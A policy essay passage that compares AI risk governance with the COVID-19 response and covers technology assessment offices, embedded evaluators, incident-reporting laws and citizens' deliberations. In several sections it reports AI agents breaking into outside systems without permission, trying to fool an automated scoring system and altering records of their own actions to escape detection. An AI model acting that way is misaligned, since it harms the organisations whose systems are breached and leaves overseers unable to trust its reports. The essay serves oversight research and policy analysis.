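Cases that double every three days grow fivefold in a week, while world output that doubles every four years, as in Christiano's definition, takes more than nine years to grow that much. If the danger from AI grew at the same rate as output, a government could spend a year writing a careful law and lose little.

However, the danger from AI may not rise in step with economic output. A new model may be able to do something that no earlier one could, such as breaking into a well-defended network, while the economy grows as smoothly as before. AI also improves over months, but AI agents act within hours. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, one agent found a way to access its files and hundreds of others were using it the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports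 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Governments have more time to make rules for AI than they had for the virus, but much less time to react once something goes wrong, so they can only rely on safeguards that are already in place.

The danger from AI is harder to measure than the danger from COVID-19 was. Countries counted cases and deaths imperfectly, but by March 2020 the figures from Italy had convinced most people that the virus was serious. AI has no equivalent of a daily death toll. Specialists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more, and an increase in reported incidents could mean that AI is behaving worse or that companies are looking harder for problems. Early COVID-19 figures had the same problem, because countries that tested few people found few cases. With AI, companies do most of the testing, on their own systems.

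### A risk with owners and customers

Nobody owned the coronavirus, while a small number of companies build the most powerful AI. That should make the risk from AI easier to control. Before any harm occurs, a government can inspect a company, fine it or stop it from releasing a model.

The companies that create the risk from AI also hold most of the information about it, and they have reasons to delay sharing bad news. Unlike a virus, an AI system may also tamper with the evidence. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents altered records of their own actions so that an automated scoring system wouldn't mark them as cheats.

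Unlike the virus, AI also has benefits for its users. Chilson and Frazier describe a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and get him care, and a US health system that uses AI to find the most urgent messages from patients. If examples like these are common, restrictions on AI could lead to deaths as well as financial losses, and a large group of people would have a reason to oppose them, as well as AI companies. COVID-19 restrictions hurt many businesses too, but those businesses would have gained if the virus had disappeared, while AI companies wouldn't gain if AI disappeared.

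One participant in the online discussion saw a reason for hope. The pandemic killed individuals and ruined businesses, but it never threatened governments, and some became more powerful. A government that thought AI might take power from it could respond with more urgency, but it might also try to build the most powerful AI first.

### Undoing mistakes and false alarms

Some AI mistakes are easy to undo. After the July attack, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research prototype that had taken part and restricted access to it, which a government cannot do with a virus. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall them. Loss of control is also hard to reverse, by definition. COVID-19 came in waves, so a government that failed in March had another chance in October, but human extinction would leave nobody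 to learn from it. Krakovna's hope that institutions improve with practice therefore applies only to dangers that first appear on a small scale.

The cost of a false alarm depends on the precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ that would otherwise occur with probability $p$. On average, it is worth taking if $pL > C$, or $p > C/L$. A stockpile of masks that costs a thousandth as much as a pandemic is worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic is above 0.1%. A precaution that costs a fifth of the loss is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%, and reasonable people will disagree about whether the danger is that likely.

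Krakovna's examples from COVID-19 were mostly inexpensive precautions. The AI equivalents would include monitoring agents during tests and having outsiders check the results. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter controls after the attack were slowing its research, but a company or government can take precautions like these even if many of the alarms prove false. Halting the development of advanced AI over a false alarm would sacrifice far more, so the failure to stockpile masks is weak support for a halt. Somebody who favours one needs separate evidence that the danger is likely or that the resulting loss would be enormous.

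Waiting for evidence is also more reasonable when a danger grows slowly. In March 2020, a week's delay meant a much larger epidemic. With AI, waiting a few months might bring better tests and a clearer idea of which rules work. This argument assumes that no model crosses a dangerous threshold in the meantime, and its main weakness is that nobody knows where such thresholds are.

### The pace of organisational change

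Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to retrain staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for errors. If they are right, AI differs from COVID-19 in an important way, because the virus spread without anyone having to adopt it.

Slow institutions can protect society from AI, but a health department that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to adopt defences against it. The three authors address this problem by urging institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their account also explains AI's effects on jobs and economic growth better than it explains accidents during development. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers during the company's internal runs, even though those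 organisations hadn't chosen to adopt the agents.

### Which crises lead to reform

Other crises may be better guides than COVID-19. Chatham House, a British international affairs think tank, compared the pandemic with the 2007–08 financial crisis and the May 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. The financial crisis led to large reforms. All the major economies were suffering at once, officials understood how the crisis spread, and central banks already had the power to act. COVID-19 was also urgent and global, but governments argued about where it came from and whom to blame, the public argued about experts, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything.

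The WannaCry ransomware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but hardly any international rules followed. Chatham House compares three cases and concludes that the response to a crisis is easier to coordinate when the crisis is narrow and technical and the field has trusted experts. Because Chatham House chose the cases itself, the comparison can't establish which conditions matter most. A crisis can also produce many new institutions that don't work. Still, WannaCry looks much more like the AI incidents of 2026 than a pandemic does.

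### Two break-ins in 2026

In both incidents, OpenAI agents working inside the company accessed outside computer systems without permission. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking skills. In the other incident, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

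The dates for Hugging Face come mainly from Forlini. Those for Medicare come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. (News agencies date the Medicare breach to 18 June, presumably because it was still 18 June in the US.)

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents break in | 8–13 July | 19 June |
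| The victim notices | By 16 July | 11 September, from an email OpenAI sent the day before |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The public learns of the incident | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | By 24 September |
| Early official response | August: 15 US states demand answers | 24 September: reports of an urgent government review |
| Later official response | 16 November: California sues OpenAI | 10 November: Australia announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

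Australia's government was slow mainly because it didn't know about the breach. The prime minister's office heard about it 92 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't email the government until 83 days after the breach, though its security team had the incident on record for at least 29 of those days. The government was responsible for the remaining nine days. OpenAI had written to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the email for a day and a half, and a weekend then passed before staff began to check it.

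With COVID-19, the delay came after the warning. Governments were warned early, but most did little in response. Better advice to ministers might have helped in 2020, but it would not have helped Australia in July 2026, when there was nothing to advise ministers about.

Australia then moved fairly quickly. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported on 24 September that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. On the same day, The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported that the government had launched a review. Two months after OpenAI's email, the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator able to fine companies, according to Information Age's *Australia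 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the government doesn't plan to legislate until 2027, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it wasn't clear whether the breach had broken any existing law.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and found out three days later that its own agents were to blame. OpenAI has since accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

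Even then, the first public account was incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. It later let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

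The investigators also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, rather than the one or two people had believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had asked for the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. The report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes.

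Some officials were still describing the incident inaccurately in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (dated with help from City & State PA, 2026) said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had written weeks earlier that the model was an internal prototype it never meant to release. The difference matters for policy because a rule that applies only when a company releases a model wouldn't have covered this one.

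California went further and sued OpenAI, calling it a public nuisance and accusing it of deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "predictable" and said it was only one of 80 known incidents (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. The state sued four months after the attack, a slow response to an emergency even though lawsuits usually take longer.

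The record fits parts of Krakovna's argument. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, but these warning signs weren't enough to prevent the July attack. There was also some learning. OpenAI searched back through billions of old agent runs, probably because of what had happened at Hugging Face, and found the Medicare breach.

So far, the governments that have responded most strongly are those with a direct stake. Australia was a victim, and OpenAI has its headquarters in California. South Korea's reforms after MERS fit this pattern. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach "minor", so if Australia passes its law in 2027, it will have learned from a far less harmful event than South Korea did.

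## Can governments see and respond to AI risks in time?

Few ministers or legislators can inspect an AI model, so they depend on institutions to tell them what it can do and what has gone wrong with it. They need advice from people with no commercial interest in AI, a way to check what companies say about their own systems, prompt reports of incidents, and a plan for who acts on which signal. Lacking any one of these can delay a response. British ministers had excellent scientific advice in early 2020 but no plan for a lockdown, and in the summer of 2026 Australia's government couldn't respond to the Medicare breach because nobody had told it.

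### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress had its own source of technical advice for 23 years, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972, after members had complained for a decade that the president's agencies had all the experts. One senator objected in 1963 that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who would spend the money if Congress approved a programme.

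The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how OTA worked. A committee chair usually requested each study. The staff, which Congress capped at 143 people for most of OTA's last decade, hired outside specialists, consulted interested groups and wrote a report that analysed the issue without recommending a policy. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the work. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers, roughly 33 a year. *The Scientist* reported that Congress and the public received the finished reports at the same time.

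Congress cut off OTA's funding in 1995, when a new Republican majority wanted smaller government. The office cost about $22 million a year. Critics called it slow and biased and argued that other agencies could do its work. The charge of bias went back to the 1980s, when OTA doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and congressman, later said that OTA had simply reported what the technology could do. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers political symbolism by far the main reason for the closure.

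The argument that other agencies could take over OTA's work has proved weak. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, did not begin technology assessments until seven years after OTA closed, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*. The center counts 157 GAO reports on science and technology over 16 years, but the Congressional Research Service counts only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, less than one a year.

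In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The Foundation for American Innovation says the team has made commendable progress but thinks GAO's risk-averse culture holds it back.

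Slowness is the old complaint about OTA that matters most for AI. Some OTA reports took 18 months or more. At that pace, a study that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have appeared around the middle of 2024, after OpenAI had replaced the model behind ChatGPT.

Germany's experience suggests that a parliamentary office can work faster. The Bundestag has had a technology assessment office since 1990, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs under contract. The office published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's launch, though this speed doesn't show that the study improved any law. Transformer describes other countries' efforts as a mixed success. Canada has a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise policymakers, and Britain brings people from industry into the civil service for a year at a time.

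Congress never repealed the law setting out what OTA does, so it could restart the office by funding it and appointing a board. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the final budget included nothing for the office. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent office would now cost close to $100 million a year, about twice OTA's last budget in today's money. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) recommends keeping GAO's team and reviving OTA alongside it, with each specialising in different work.

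A revived OTA still couldn't test an AI model, because the 1972 law forbids it from running laboratories or test facilities. But the law does let its board, by majority vote, demand documents and witnesses. That power might be more useful for AI than it was for missile defence, since private companies hold much of the evidence about AI.

### Companies, lobbyists and fellows

Without OTA, legislators get much of their technical advice from people with a stake in the outcome. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on federal lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million. The total, $48.5 million, is slightly more than OTA's last annual budget, which Transformer puts at $45 million in today's money. Google and Meta also lobby on many other subjects, so the total overstates what these companies spent on AI lobbying.

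Companies' briefings can still be worth hearing. Their engineers know the most about how the newest models work, and may be the only people who know anything about unreleased ones. Congress also can't match their salaries. But a company's experts are least reliable on the questions legislators most need to settle. Samuel Hammond, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but earns its money from the chip sales that Congress wants to regulate.

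Fellowships are a partial remedy. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's own foundation trains conservative staff, some of whom arrive with no instructions beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI". Critics object that such programmes often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, especially if the fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress doesn't just hire the people itself. (He has argued for reviving OTA since at least 2018.)

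A legislator who hears from Nvidia and then from a GAO analyst is better informed than one who hears from either alone. Kosar describes the analyst's main use as helping legislators understand "what they're not being told". An analyst can do that for chip prices or published research, but knows no more than the legislator about how an unreleased model behaves unless someone has checked the company's account.

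### What government testers can check

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, can do some of this checking. Unlike most of the civil service, it can pay above the usual limits to attract specialists. Its staff test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with making biological weapons, and whether users can get around a model's safeguards.

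In its latest cybersecurity test, the institute asked two OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network that it had built with no deliberate way in. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models succeeded in every completed run. The test was easier for them in some ways because there were no defenders, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the result supported OpenAI's own classification of the models as a critical cybersecurity risk, which gives ministers evidence that doesn't come from the company.

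The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 it found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI says that an attacker could have combined them with another trick to take over the agent's session about half the time, and that it fixed them within one business day.

Both bodies developed through voluntary agreements with companies, so a company could give them less time or access when the results might embarrass it. They can also measure what a finished model does on request better than what a model does unprompted during development. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Models can also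 behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo concludes that outsiders have to work inside the companies. Apollo now does this itself, so it gains from the argument, but the attack did involve a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

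On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, had begun work. OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ a good deal. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two OpenAI agreements, taken from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

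| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
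| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions in a meaningful way |

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, but an employee with a worry may not want the company to know who raised it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

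A more serious limit is that Transluce's agreement doesn't let it publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype in the Hugging Face attack was such a model. If Transluce found another internal model preparing a similar attack, its full report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public, so a government that relied on the published version wouldn't learn of the danger.

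Anthropic's terms look better on paper, and an assessment has already tested its openness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. For this report Anthropic could remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. A separate agreement presumably covered this assessment, but a reader who knew only the October announcement would have expected to see more.

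Outside access still produced useful information. In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was only just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was true, but many readers would have taken it to mean well short of double. METR suggested "roughly two", which would have been more informative.

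Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where supervisors station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but the comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can demand records and order a bank to change its behaviour. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and the announced terms give it no power to stop a model's training or use. A bank examiner's salary also doesn't depend on one bank's goodwill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work.

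Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit credible organisations, but says the company hasn't kept its promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. For now, these schemes are better at catching a company's mistakes than at informing a government. Because companies admit evaluators voluntarily, they can also stop admitting them, perhaps just when the evaluators have found something alarming.

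### Laws on reporting incidents

Reporting laws require companies to share safety information they might otherwise withhold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first such law in the United States for developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public doesn't see the individual reports, though the office is due to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

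New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must also publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will report to the state, which is placing its oversight office in the department that supervises banks and insurers. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine.

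Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Companies choose what to write in their frameworks and incident reports, but an auditor can check whether a company did what its framework promised. The audits don't start until 2028, though, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out that there are still no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. Without standards, a company could satisfy an audit requirement by hiring an undemanding auditor.

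The Medicare breach is a good test of whether these laws would have helped in 2026, because delay was the main problem. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed the Australian government on 10 September. If the deadline had run from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August, 26 days before it. But the breach was already 54 days old by 12 August, and no reporting deadline can shorten the time a company takes to notice what its own agents have done.

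Even those savings are generous to the laws, because the report would have gone to California or New York rather than to Australia. SB 53 probably didn't require one at all. As California enacted it, the law covers four kinds of incident:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
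- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach injured nobody, and the public accounts don't describe the agent as deceiving OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack might count as the fourth kind, because some agents altered records of their own actions. OpenAI could argue that this happened during a test of hacking skills, but California could reply that the test wasn't designed to provoke deception. In any case, OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it identified its agents, sooner than either deadline would have required.

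A high threshold is useful because an office that received a report every time an agent opened the wrong file would soon stop reading the reports. But the most useful warnings often come from incidents in which nobody was hurt, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of near misses. A law that requires reports only after death or injury will miss many similar incidents in AI. SB 53 partly makes up for this by also requiring large developers to send the emergency office regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries could give officials early notice of a danger, if the office has staff who can tell whether an assessment is thorough.

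Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It lists loss of control among the incidents that the Department of Energy might have to evaluate. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced models. Neither federal proposal has become law. Legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 bills on AI this year.

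### Warning levels for loss of control

A report is useful only if its recipient knows how alarmed to be. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the steps an enemy would take before an attack and then watch for them. Their paper for IST, the think tank behind the survey of national security practitioners, lists seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI system. The system might scheme, deceive people, manipulate them, resist shutdown or obtain resources without permission. It might also pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training, or drift away from its intended behaviour over time. The paper then sorts the evidence into levels.

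| Level | What people have observed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None of the signs, in research or in use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
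| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work and harm occurs on a large scale |

The scale gives officials and engineers a shared vocabulary, and it separates what a model might do from what somebody has seen one do. It would be hard to apply in a crisis, though, because two competent officials could rate the same incident three levels apart. The Hugging Face attack began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents broke into a real company, coordinated with one another and altered records, which covers three of the seven signs, including concealment. That suggests level 4, unless level 4 also requires the incidents to be widespread.

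Weather services avoid this problem by tying each warning to a measurement, such as wind speed. AI has few such measurements, but officials could agree on some simple ones, for example whether an agent has accessed a computer outside the company without permission. The attack would have met this test on its first day, and applying the test requires no judgement about whether a model was "scheming".

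The paper also leaves concrete countermeasures to later publications, and because it is a think tank's proposal, nobody has to declare a level. Both limitations matter more than the wording of the table. A warning is of little use if nobody has decided in advance how to respond, which was the UK governments' mistake in early 2020.

### Emergency plans and exercises

Governments have begun to prepare, mostly for attacks on computer systems. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises with AI companies and other partners, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how they can voluntarily share information about security incidents that involve AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the federal government's broader incident response instructions. These preparations would help if criminals attacked an AI company, but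 they are less suited to an attack by the company's own AI agents that the company hasn't noticed.

IST ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis, and both included elements of a loss of control over AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed a real gap in how people understood the consequences. IST had designed the exercises to check its working group's view that policymakers know much less about loss of control than AI companies and researchers do, so the result deserves some caution.

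A workable plan for responding to AI incidents would specify which official can ask a company to shut down its agents at any hour, whether the company has to comply, and who warns the organisations under attack. In the summer of 2026, it seems that nobody in government had that job, the victims had to find out for themselves or wait for an email, and the company decided everything else. A government could test its arrangements cheaply by replaying the Hugging Face attack with its own officials and the companies' security teams, and timing how long it takes for someone with the authority to stop the agents to learn about them.

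## What happens when ordinary people study AI policy together?

An ordinary survey on AI policy mostly records first reactions. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are meant to show what people would think after hearing several sides, questioning experts and talking to one another. Organizers of both choose participants by lottery. A deliberative poll ends with a questionnaire, and a citizens' assembly with a list of recommendations.

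### How the two methods work

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, came up with the deliberative poll in 1988. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* sets out the steps:

1. The organisers poll a random sample of the public.
2. They invite members of the sample to an event and send them briefing materials that put the case for and against each proposal.
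3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and decide what to ask the experts.
4. Experts who disagree with each other answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again.

Participants don't have to agree, and moderators avoid a show of hands because it might pressure people in the minority. The results are percentages from before and after the discussions.

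Many of these polls now take place by video. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes Stanford's platform, which more than 30,000 people had used by December 2025. Each room usually holds 8 to 15 people, and software moderates by running a queue of speakers, cutting off long speeches and privately prompting quiet people to speak, sometimes by suggesting an argument the group has neglected. Like Stanford's human moderators, the software doesn't correct false statements, so a mistake stands unless another participant or an expert challenges it.

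Meeting online seems to do little harm to the results. In a Finnish experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Gelauff and colleagues, who helped build the platform, admit that it has no substitute for the coffee breaks and shared meals where people get to know those they disagree with.

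Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually write to thousands of randomly chosen residents and then draw the members from those who volunteer. They use quotas or weights in this second draw to keep the group close to the population in age, sex, education and so on. Over several days, members hear from experts, work in small groups with facilitators, draft proposals and vote on them. Because members write the proposals themselves, an assembly can produce ideas that its organisers would never have put in a questionnaire, but there is no earlier measure of support to compare the final vote with.

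### What a control group adds

Suppose 200 people take part in a deliberative poll on whether companies should have to offer human review of AI decisions. Another 250 people answer the same questionnaires on the same dates but don't attend.

| Support for human review | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 50% | 64% | +14 points |
| Control group | 51% | 56% | +5 points |

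Without the control group, the organisers would credit the event with 14 points. But people who stayed at home also moved by 5 points, perhaps because of something in the news or because the first questionnaire made them think. The best estimate of the event's effect is the difference between the two changes:

$$(64 - 50) - (56 - 51) = 9 \text{ points}$$

This subtraction assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A control group of people who turned the invitation down may follow the news less closely than the people who accepted it. A Norwegian deliberative poll by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues avoided the problem by having two groups discuss different topics, so that each could serve as the other's control. One topic was the use of AI in public services, such as deciding where to settle refugees and whom to release on parole. According to the summary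 in *Science and Technology*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, participants grew more supportive of AI in these decisions as they learned more about them.

Even a perfect control group can't show whether it was the briefing, the experts or the discussion that changed people's minds. To find out, organisers would have to give some participants the briefing without the discussion.

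Some AI deliberations have only before-and-after figures. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports online dialogues about how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. In each dialogue, the share of participants who said the public had useful insights into the issue rose. The dialogue may have convinced them, or they may have been reluctant to tell the organisers that the public had little to contribute.

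### A national poll on the Colorado AI Act

In October 2025, Stanford's lab asked people to consider an actual law. Colorado had passed its AI Act in 2024, and New Mexico Legislature's *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act, SB24-205* describes it as the first comprehensive AI legislation in the United States. It was mainly about software that helps to decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, rather than about chatbots. The original act required developers of such systems, and the businesses that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, lists several other provisions:

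- People could correct wrong personal data that a system had used in a decision about them.
- They could appeal to a human reviewer where this was technically feasible.
- Businesses had to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system.
- Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

Laws like this suit deliberation because the difficulties are in the details. Most people will support a right of appeal, but it does little for a rejected tenant if the reviewer has two minutes per case and usually approves the software's decision.

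*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of developers and businesses. The lab's summary doesn't include how opinions changed or any knowledge scores.

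Group size limits what the poll could detect. If the lab compared only final answers, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls would be about ±9 points for the national sample and ±18 for Colorado (for an opinion that half of people hold). Comparing each person's answers before and after can narrow these margins, because much of what a person thinks stays the same. Still, a 10-point effect in Colorado alone would be hard to tell from chance. The Colorado group is better for showing whether people there reacted very differently from other Americans.

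The discussions were also short. Gelauff and colleagues list an event on AI policies with 2.5 hours of scheduled discussion, though they date it to September and count 186 people, which doesn't match the lab's figures. They report that participants spent a total of 364 hours in the rooms, or just under two hours each. If a group of 12 divided that time equally among its members and five topics, each person would have about two minutes to speak on each topic. Participants could also learn from listening and from the briefing materials, but a change of mind after two hours of discussion isn't equivalent to one after several days.

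Colorado narrowed the law in 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the new version drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law.

### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

A month after the Stanford poll, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends on AI at EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in unusual detail how they were recruited. Letters went to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. 734 people answered an online survey, and 177 of them were willing to attend for four days.

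Survey respondents were fairly evenly divided on AI's effect on society, with 37% positive, 31% negative and 30% neutral. Most (70%) wanted the authorities to regulate AI's development strictly, and 90% thought AI systems should always tell people that they are talking to a machine. The most common worry was malicious uses such as hacking, which left 81% very or extremely concerned, compared with 63% for AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable and 59% for job losses.

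The organisers then drew 40 members from the 177 volunteers, setting each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to targets for age, sex, education and political views. The table shows where this worked.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
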